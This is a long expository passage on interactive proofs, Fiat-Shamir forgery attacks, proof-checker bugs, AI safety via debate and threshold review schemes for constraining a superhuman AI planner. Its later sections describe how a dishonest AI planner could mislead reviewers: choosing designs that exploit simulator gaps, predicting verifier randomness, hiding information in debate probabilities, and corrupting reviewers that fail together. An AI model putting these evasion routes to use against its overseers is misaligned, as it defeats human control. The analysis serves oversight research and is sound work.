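The prover therefore has two chances to get a false sum accepted, each with probability at most 1/101, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Computing power does not improve these odds, because the prover has to send each line before it sees the number used to test it. In general, the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the number system (*A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025)). With a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 101, the error in the example would be about 2⁻⁶⁰. *Formal Verification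 of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of the protocol's soundness.

### Claims that the verifier could never work out

The claim about the formula with 100 variables becomes a claim about a sum. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c, which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the polynomials for all the clauses gives a polynomial that is 1 for each solution of the formula and 0 for every other assignment. Its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions, which the prover claims is 0.

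With 430 clauses and a prime near 2¹²⁸, the prover sends about 1,400 numbers over 100 rounds, and the soundness error is below 2⁻¹¹⁷. The verifier finishes in a fraction of a second. An honest prover following the protocol directly would have to go through about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

Thirteen days after this result, according to the dates in *Lecture Notes 22*, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. She can if there is a move for her such that, for every reply, there is another move for her, and so on until she wins. Shamir turned each "for every" into a product and each "there is" into an expression like the one for "or". Products make the degree grow quickly, so his protocol includes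 extra steps to reduce it.

His theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier through questions and answers. The other half of the equation is easier to prove. For any such protocol, a computer can go through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory, and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. So a single prover, even with unlimited computing power, cannot convince an efficient verifier of the answers to problems outside PSPACE.

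The verifier's coin tosses are essential. If a prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the protocol would be no more powerful than a written proof of polynomial length.

### Delegating a feasible calculation

Protocols for such hard problems are of little practical use if no real prover can do the honest work, but for some easier problems that work is feasible. Suppose a company wants to count the trios of mutual friends in a network of a million people. Its table of who is friends with whom has 10¹² entries, but there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible trios.

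The company can hire an untrusted contractor to count the trios and check the answer with the sum-check protocol. Twenty bits are enough to number a million people, so the sum runs over 60 variables, 20 for each member of the trio. The protocol uses a polynomial that agrees with the table wherever the inputs are 0s and 1s. The contractor sends 60 messages of three numbers each. For the final check, the company can evaluate the polynomial at three random points by going through the table a few times.

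*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) generalised this to a large class of calculations, using a protocol first presented in 2008. The protocol treats the calculation as a circuit of simple gates arranged in layers, where each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each use of sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about a random point in the previous layer. The final claim is about the input, which the verifier already has.

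For a circuit with S gates in d layers and an input of length n, the costs are:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | Polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | n, times a polynomial in d and log S |
| Communication | d, times a power of log S |
| Soundness error | 1/2, or 2⁻⁴⁰ after 40 independent repetitions |

Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about a dishonest prover's computing power. They restrict only the honest prover, which in earlier protocols had to do super-polynomial work even for easy problems.

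The verifier saves a lot of work when the circuit is wide and shallow, so that many processors could share the calculation. If each step depends on the one before, d is about as large as S, and the verifier saves nothing. The verifier also needs a short description of the circuit, because reading the full wiring diagram would take as long as running the calculation. The guarantee covers the stated circuit and the verifier's copy of the input. If the contractor also supplied the friendship table, the company would learn only that the count is right for that table.

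### Arguments

In 1988 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau described systems that are sound only if the prover's computing power is limited. Cryptographers now call these systems arguments, to distinguish them from proofs. As with commitments, the designer chooses which party to assume has limited computing power.

Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs, but their messages can be very short. Joe Kilian's argument from the early 1990s rewrites a proof in a longer form that spreads any mistake across the whole text, so the verifier can catch a false proof with good probability by reading a few random entries. This works only if the prover cannot change the entries after learning which ones the verifier wants to read.

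The prover therefore commits to the whole proof with a tree of hashes. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one 32-byte value remains, which it sends to the verifier. For a proof with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, the prover can later show any entry along with 30 hashes (960 bytes) that link it to that value. To show a different entry at the same position, it would need a collision in the hash function. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one, and could then pick each entry after seeing the verifier's question.

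The shortest arguments in use today, called SNARKs, need no exchange of messages between prover and verifier. The prover publishes a few hundred bytes that anyone can check in milliseconds. Some SNARKs rely on elliptic curves and on a setup in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept those numbers, or who could break the elliptic curve, could forge a proof of any claim. Others use only hash functions and need no secret setup, but their proofs are longer.

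### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published what is now the usual way to remove the interaction between prover and verifier. Instead of waiting for a random challenge, the prover hashes the claim and all its messages so far and uses the result as the challenge. Anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the record. This is convenient for software that has to convince thousands of strangers, but it changes what a given soundness error means.

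Suppose the error is 2⁻⁴⁰. A prover who lies to a live verifier gets one try, and the verifier sees if it fails. If the challenge comes from a hash instead, the prover can try in private, changing an unimportant detail in a message and hashing again until the challenge lets the false claim pass. That takes about 1.1 trillion attempts, or 18 minutes on a machine that makes a billion a second, and the verifier sees only the attempt that worked. As a rule of thumb, the error grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so designers aim for something like 2⁻¹²⁸, which leaves an error of 2⁻⁴⁸ after 2⁸⁰ attempts.

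Hashing can weaken protocols with many rounds much more. If a liar survives each round with probability one half, 40 rounds give an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ with a live verifier. With hashing, the liar can retry each round until it succeeds before moving on to the next. Each round takes two attempts on average, so the forgery takes about 80. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov describe this loss and a practical example in *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*. Several libraries that let a group share control of a cryptocurrency key used a proof with a soundness error of about 2⁻³² in the relevant attack. The group would have punished a member caught by a live check. Because the libraries used a hash, a dishonest member could keep restarting until the forgery worked, and eventually recover the group's key.

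The hash must also cover everything that affects the verifier's calculation. Many versions of sum-check have the prover send only the constant term of each line, because the verifier can work out the slope from the previous claim. In the example, the constant 4 and the claimed sum 13 give the slope 13 − 2 × 4 = 5. Suppose the hash covers these constants but leaves out the claimed sum:

1. The prover sends the constants 5 and 12. The hash turns them into challenges, say 20 and 3.
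2. The verifier will compare its final result with g(20, 3) = 202, which is 0 modulo 101.
3. If the claimed sum is H, the verifier's rules give 60H − 645 as the final result. The prover solves 60H − 645 = 0 modulo 101 and finds H = 36.
4. The prover claims that the sum is 36. The verifier works out the lines 26X + 5 and −4Y + 12, finds that every check succeeds, and accepts, although the true sum is 13.

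*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security company OtterSec, reports mistakes of this kind in six systems for proving that a program ran correctly: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. OtterSec could forge proofs of impossible statements, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers have since fixed all six systems, each with a line or two of code. OtterSec partly blames academic papers, which usually describe the conversation and leave programmers to decide what to hash.

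### False claims with any hash function

Even when the hash is used carefully, the standard security proofs leave a theoretical gap. They treat the hash as a truly random function, whose outputs nobody can predict without querying it. But a real hash function is a short program, and the claim being proved can be about a program that contains it.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to attack a widely studied argument based on the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues. In simplified form, a program has two outputs, and the verifier treats them as the values of a line at X = 0 and X = 1, then tests that line at a random point r. The attackers write a program that runs the hash function itself, computes r, and outputs −r and 1 − r. The line through these values is X − r, which is 0 at r. The prover then claims that both outputs are 0. The line for the claimed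 outputs is 0 everywhere, including at r, so the test succeeds, although −r and 1 − r can never both be 0.

A live verifier would pick r after the program had run, so the false claim would almost certainly fail. The attack works with any real hash function in place of the live verifier. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed that, for any program and any output, an attacker can write a second program that always behaves identically to the first, then forge a proof that the second program produced that output.

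Bruce Schneier does not expect this to lead to practical attacks. He calls the circumstances "highly contrived" in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, and notes that researchers have published examples of insecure uses of the method since 1986. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, when a program generates the statement they prove. He also proves that computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program restores security in that setting.

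The attack requires control of the program that the proof is about. A bank that proves facts about its own accounting software is not exposed to it, but an untrusted planner that writes software and then proves it safe has the necessary control. A reviewer who can exchange messages with the planner does not need the hash, because the reviewer can pick the challenges during the exchange. The original protocol is then sound against any prover.

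### Several provers who cannot talk

A verifier can check more if it can question two provers separately, as police do with suspects. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced this model in 1988.

Suppose the provers claim that a formula with 1,000 three-part clauses has a solution. The verifier picks a random clause and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables. It asks the second prover for the value of one of those variables, also picked at random. It accepts if the first prover's values make the clause true and the two provers agree on the shared variable.

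The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its answers form a fixed list of values for all the variables. If the formula has no solution, this list leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. The verifier picks that clause with probability at least 1/1,000, and the first prover must then give values that either leave the clause unsatisfied or differ from the list on at least one variable. If they differ, the verifier picks a variable where they do with probability at least 1/3. The verifier therefore rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/3,000 in each run, and about 83,000 runs bring the soundness error down to 2⁻⁴⁰, though better protocols need far fewer.

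The check works however much computing power the provers have and whatever strategy they agree on beforehand. But if the first prover can tell the second which clause it received, they can always give matching answers, and the check is worthless. In November 1989 Nisan showed that two provers could convince a verifier of the value of a permanent, about two weeks before he and his colleagues did so with one prover. By 1990 László Babai, Fortnow and Lund had shown that isolated provers can convince an efficient verifier even when the solution is exponentially long and the verifier could never read it all.

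Distance can keep provers from communicating, as in Kent's commitments. Provers 3,000 kilometres apart would have to answer within 10 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel between them. If the provers are two programs on the same server, the verifier has to rule out communication through shared files, network connections and the timing of their work. In some protocols, provers who share entangled quantum particles can also coordinate their answers without sending any message.

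Encryption can replace the physical separation between two provers. The verifier sends both questions to one prover, each encrypted under a different key, using a scheme that lets the prover compute its answers without decrypting the questions. This brings back a hardness assumption. It also gives the prover more freedom than two isolated provers would have, because its two answers can depend on each other in any way, as long as neither reveals anything about the other question. Physicists call this a no-signalling strategy, and *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) highlights its connection to delegated computation. Some protocols that are sound against isolated provers fail against no-signalling strategies, so designers have to prove soundness against this stronger kind of cheating.

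### What soundness still needs

The soundness of an interactive proof depends on the verifier's coins and software and on the wording of the claim, but not on the prover's computing power.

The prover must not be able to predict the challenges. If the prover in the sum-check example knew that the first challenge would be 10, it could falsely claim a sum of 14 and send the line 90X + 63. The line's values at 0 and 1 are 63 and 52, which add up to 14 modulo 101. Its value at 10 is 54, the same as the true line's, so the prover could answer truthfully from then on. A planner that had influenced the verifier's random number generator could do this every time.

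The verifier's software has to be correct. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel, the small core program that checks each step of a proof. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). That bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Another bug, fixed six days later, also worked against the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

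Using a second checker helps only partly. The independent checker nanoda did not have that second bug, but Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda (Lean (2026)). In September the security company Trail of Bits, working with GPT-5.6, found a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings, and used it to get Lean to accept a bogus proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). Developers fixed these bugs quickly, but a more capable prover would probably find others before its reviewers did.

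The claim has to be a formal statement that means what the reader thinks it means. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that language models sometimes replace a claim with an easier one to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. A checker will accept the proof because the new claim is true.

Google's Quantum AI group ran into a subtler version of the problem. It had designed quantum circuits for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography and wanted to show how small they were without revealing them. It published an argument that a certain program, given a secret circuit, had tested it on 9,024 random inputs and counted its parts. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a forged result that passed Google's original verifier:

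| | Google's circuit with fewest gates | Google's circuit with fewest qubits | Forged circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, the costliest kind | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates. Google's program did not check that each operation code was valid, and certain invalid codes made it carry out the operation without counting it. It also allowed a circuit to use the same qubit as input and output. This can erase the qubit, which real quantum gates cannot do. Trail of Bits did not break the argument system. The program did run and report those numbers, but those numbers were no longer evidence about a quantum circuit. Google has patched the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

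### Claims about what a plan will do

If a claim is about a calculation, a careful reviewer can make the formal statement match what people mean. But a formal statement about a plan's effects in the world has to include a model of the world, and no proof system can check whether that model is accurate.

Suppose a planner proposes a chemical plant with 40 valves, each open or closed, and the reviewers have a simulator that calculates the pressure for any setting. The planner could use a sum-check to prove that none of the 2⁴⁰ settings takes the simulated pressure above 8 bar. Even a planner with unlimited computing power could not get a false claim accepted, and the reviewers would run only a tiny part of the calculation themselves.

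The proof would not show that the simulator accounts for corrosion, or for a worker who jams a valve half open. Similarly, in the formal proof about the reactor, the verifier can check that line 5 follows but not that the pump is on whenever the reactor is running. The claim also covers only pressure, so the plant could stay below 8 bar and still leak solvent into a river.

These gaps matter more when the planner is very capable, because it chooses the plan as well as proving things about it. Many designs may satisfy the pressure claim, and the simulator is badly wrong about some of them. If the planner benefits from one of those, it can submit that design with a valid proof. Soundness prevents proofs of false statements, but it doesn't stop a planner from searching for true statements that mislead. A better simulator makes such designs harder to find, but the reviewers cannot calculate how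 much harder.

Claims about software come closer to the ideal because a program is already a formal object, but the proof still covers less than users may expect. In April 2026, kirancodes.me (2026) reported bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that its developers had partly proved correct in Lean. One bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct, and another was in the code that reads archive files, which the proofs did not cover.

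Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that captures what people mean by some of the most important claims, such as that a plan will not harm anyone. Reviewers of such claims have to rely on human judgement, possibly helped by a second AI system that argues against the plan.

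## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

The proofs in the previous section work for claims that can be stated formally. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for claims that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

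Suppose a person asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska, and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of the passport, but can judge the last statement. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call a central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

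### How a dispute narrows to one step

Suppose one system, the proposer, claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't want to test all 64. The rules require the proposer to divide its count between the two halves of the range. The other system, the critic, then picks the half whose count it says is wrong.

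| Range | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 57 |

The proposer has ended up claiming that 57 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 19 and rules for the critic.

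Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so when the proposer's total is false, at least one of the two halves is also false, and the critic can dispute it. If the proposer had started with the correct count, 18, and split it correctly each time, the critic could only have led the judge to a number the proposer had described correctly. For the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, the debate would take 200 rounds.

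Irving and colleagues proved that the same approach works for every problem in PSPACE. Each such problem has a polynomial-time judge before whom the side with the right answer wins if both sides play optimally. The proof is short because a debate is already a game of limited length, like the board game in the previous section, and every PSPACE problem can be written as such a game.

The judge does not have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

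### Why the judge needs a second system

The critic is useful when a plan or a contract raises questions that only a person can answer, such as whether a clause is fair. Without such questions, the sum-check protocol and Shamir's extension of it let a single prover convince a verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. These protocols need a formula that the verifier can evaluate at points outside the sum, such as (10, 7) in the sum-check example, where the sum used only 0s and 1s. Nobody has a formula for a person's judgement or can ask a person a question that lies between two real ones.

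Complexity theorists model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the debate theorem still holds for calculations that consult an oracle, while Shamir's theorem does not. A debate only has to reach one disputed step, and the judge can ask a person about that step.

### Obfuscated arguments

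The debate theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power. In the example, the critic needed to know how many primes each half contained. Counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. A real critic might be certain that a claim is false without knowing which half of the argument contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described this problem in 2020 and called such arguments obfuscated. They give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that the number has no prime factors, picks some number X, and gives two reasons:

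1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

Both systems can determine that at least one of these statements is false. But a critic that could reliably identify the false one could factor the number by doing so repeatedly. A critic that guesses has to be right about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor. In almost every debate it ends up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge rules for the proposer.

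An honest proposer with a long argument looks much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. A dishonest critic can say that the honest argument probably contains an error somewhere, though it can't say where. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so are almost all the steps of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in its own proof would be much easier to find. They were more concerned about debates between people. Their team had people debate physics questions before human judges, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

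The method takes no special skill. The debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer, that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true. The debater then repeats the process to support that claim. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect that the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a written proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check using random numbers. Debate could still save the judge a lot of reading, but it would no longer let the judge check claims far beyond what the debaters could write down in full.

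### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept that limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and get a strong guarantee in return. The proposer writes out every step of its argument, the critic names one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If assessing a contract took 10,000 separate judgements, a person would make only a handful of them.

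The honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. A dishonest proposer must write down at least one false step, and an honest critic finds it by checking the steps in order. If the proposer is honest, a dishonest critic cannot name a false step because there are none. The proof does not require a hardness assumption.

This form of debate assumes that there is a complete argument a person could check step by step, and that the proposer can write it out. Both systems must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step.

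People often disagree, so a second version lets the proposer state a probability instead. Suppose the systems are reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and the proposer says that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people and rules for the proposer if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

If a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements, the proposer could change it completely by shifting the probability of each by a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore requires that shifting the probabilities by at most some small amount changes the probability of the conclusion by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

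That number can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol rejects a probability that appears to be off by 1/600 or more, and requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step to measure the error. A more careful analysis could probably reduce this, but measuring a probability that precisely still takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

The tolerance also lets the proposer pass the judge information about an unrelated question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a proposer can do this by shifting its probabilities slightly in a pattern, and still win. The amount of information may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper reduces the problem by having the critic look for shifts that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work. A planner could therefore win an honest debate about whether a plan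 is safe while influencing what the reviewers believe about another matter.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out every step of a very long argument is impossible. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to narrowing the dispute step by step, but no longer ask the critic to find the error. The proposer (the "prover") breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic (the "estimator") estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward equal to the size of the error in the estimate. Otherwise it loses that amount.

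Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The theorem covers provers and estimators with limited computing power. For any strategy a dishonest prover uses, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low while using only moderately more computation than the prover. How much more depends on the number of subclaims, because the bound includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate, so developers would have to rely on training to find an equally good one.

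An honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer all its subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose a prover argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. At least a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. Even if all ten are true, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. Each of those estimates is off by only 0.1, but the estimator has given a true conclusion a probability of 0.

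The reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks with each level of the debate. After five levels it is about 1/4,000 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, as may be the case for many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors consider this the safer kind of error, because a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability.

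The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so a prover might still lie successfully on a particular one. The first version of the theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

### Random checks instead of an opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments, with a guarantee for every individual question. The proposer lists its subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, and the proposer loses immediately if the conclusion is too sensitive. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the proposer breaks that one down in the same way. After an agreed number of levels,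 a person judges the single claim that remains.

Suppose the proposer says that 66 out of 99 papers support its conclusion, which needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. Checking one entry at random then finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, just over a quarter. If the proposer had claimed 50 papers, a single false entry would be enough to mislead the judge, and a random check would find it with probability only 1/50.

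With five levels like the first case, each debate has at least a 1/1,024 chance of catching a false conclusion. Each debate needs one human judgement, and the chance that 5,000 debates all fail to catch the false conclusion is below 1%. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion.

The critic does not need to know which subclaims are false, and the proposer's computing power does not affect its chance of getting caught. The protocol assumes that people judge the final claims correctly.

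Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such protocol that reliably catches false conclusions needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, where d is the number of levels. A better protocol would have to exploit either the proposer's limits or some structure in how people judge.

If the critic only makes random checks, a second AI system may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They designed single-prover protocols for calculations whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. One protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, while another takes fewer rounds but is sound only against a computationally bounded prover. In both, the verifier needs a number of human answers roughly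 proportional to 1/ε.

### Experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters were search programs that saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. With debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine wrong digits to win. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

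These results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie when both sides play nearly optimally, even before a poor judge. The rules helped the honest side, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without the requirement to name a digit, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates.

Later experiments used reading comprehension. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to difficult questions about a long text. The arguments did not make people more accurate, even with a second round of counterarguments. Longer debates worked better in a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people who had read a story debated before judges who had not. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who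 argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% and 48%. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently beat a single adviser, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

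In the successful reading experiments, the debaters' main advantage over the judge is that they know more, and they can quote the text to prove a point. Irving and colleagues had suggested this kind of test because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks. It is a good test of whether judges can settle a narrow dispute correctly, though the answer may depend on presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) varies the style of debates while keeping the evidence and conclusions fixed, and argues that judges' biases undermine debate as a method.

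Reading experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater who has read the story can usually find the passage that refutes a lie. The theorems for computationally limited debaters deal with lies that neither side can locate. The physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano test that case more closely, since the honest debaters had no easy way to find the flaw.

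## Whether these guarantees would hold against a superhuman planner

In a debate between AI systems, a person judges the final claim and may get it wrong. One-time pads, secret sharing and interactive proofs don't rely on such a judgement or assume any limit on the attacker's computing power, so they look like natural ways to constrain an AI system more capable than the people who review its plans. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof the only path to controlling such systems. However intelligent an AI becomes, they write, "it can't do what is provably impossible".

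A proof shows that something is impossible in a mathematical model. Whether it is also impossible for a particular planner running on a particular computer depends on how well the model fits them.

### An argument with four premises

Suppose a laboratory lets an AI planner design chemical experiments, and a robot runs an experiment only if the plan carries a valid one-time authentication tag. The robot picks the tag key at random and splits it among seven AI reviewers using Shamir's secret sharing. Each reviewer checks the plan against a written safety test and, if the plan passes, sends the robot a share of the tag. Any three shares are enough to produce the tag, but two reviewers can neither produce it by themselves nor stop the other five from producing it.

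The case that even a superhuman planner could not get a harmful experiment run has four premises:

1. A planner that controls at most two reviewers cannot forge a tag with a chance of success above 2⁻⁴⁰, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. The planner controls at most two reviewers.
3. The key is random, the planner has not seen it, and the planner can affect the reviewers and the robot only by submitting plans.
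4. No plan that passes the safety test causes the harm that the laboratory wants to prevent.

If p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the chances that premises 2, 3 and 4 are false, the chance of harm is at most

2⁻⁴⁰ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

The first term is about one in a trillion. If there is a 1% chance that a technician set up the robot wrongly, the total is at least 1%, however long the key is. The chance that a premise is false also depends on the planner, because a planner can look for a plan that makes it false, whereas a disk fails at the same rate whoever uses it.

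### What the theorem covers

The claim about forging tags is the safest part of the argument. Its proof requires only counting keys, and no mathematical discovery changes the count. A published proof can contain a mistake, as Rabin and Ben-Or's did, but a computer can check the proof. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, one program that can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long.

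Sending the shares over links that use public-key encryption would bring back a hardness assumption, as it would for the private channels in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol. The laboratory can avoid this by having someone deliver the shares in person. For a million plans of up to a megabyte each, every reviewer needs about 6 megabytes of key material, which fits on a memory stick.

When a system relies on a hard problem, people trust it because the algorithms the field knows can't solve that problem efficiently. This is usually reasonable, because attackers read the same papers as designers and rarely know much better methods. Against a superhuman planner, reviewers would be the weaker side, and AI models have already found attacks that expert reviewers missed. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves one limit on weaker reviewers: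 under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter outside a model cannot always tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

### Seven reviewers or one

The argument also requires that at most two of the seven reviewers fail. A reviewer counts as corrupted if the planner controls it, deceives it or finds a plan that it misreads. Suppose each reviewer fails on 5% of the harmful plans it sees.

If the reviewers fail independently, the chance that a particular three fail and the other four do not is 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.01%. Multiplying by the 35 ways to choose three reviewers out of seven, and adding the small chance that more than three fail, gives a chance of about 0.4% that at least three fail. If all seven always fail on the same plans, the chance is 5%, the same as with one reviewer.

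| How the reviewers fail | Seven reviewers, two failures allowed | 31 reviewers, ten failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| A tenth of each reviewer's failures affect all of them at once | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Adding reviewers makes independent failures almost irrelevant, but it does nothing about the shared ones.

Software engineers met this problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a vote on the results. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

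Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The rules forbade them to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests on every version and compared the results with those of a separate program they had tested heavily.

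Six of the versions never failed, and on average a version failed 0.07% of the tests. If versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed in the same test about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. Three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these cases. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

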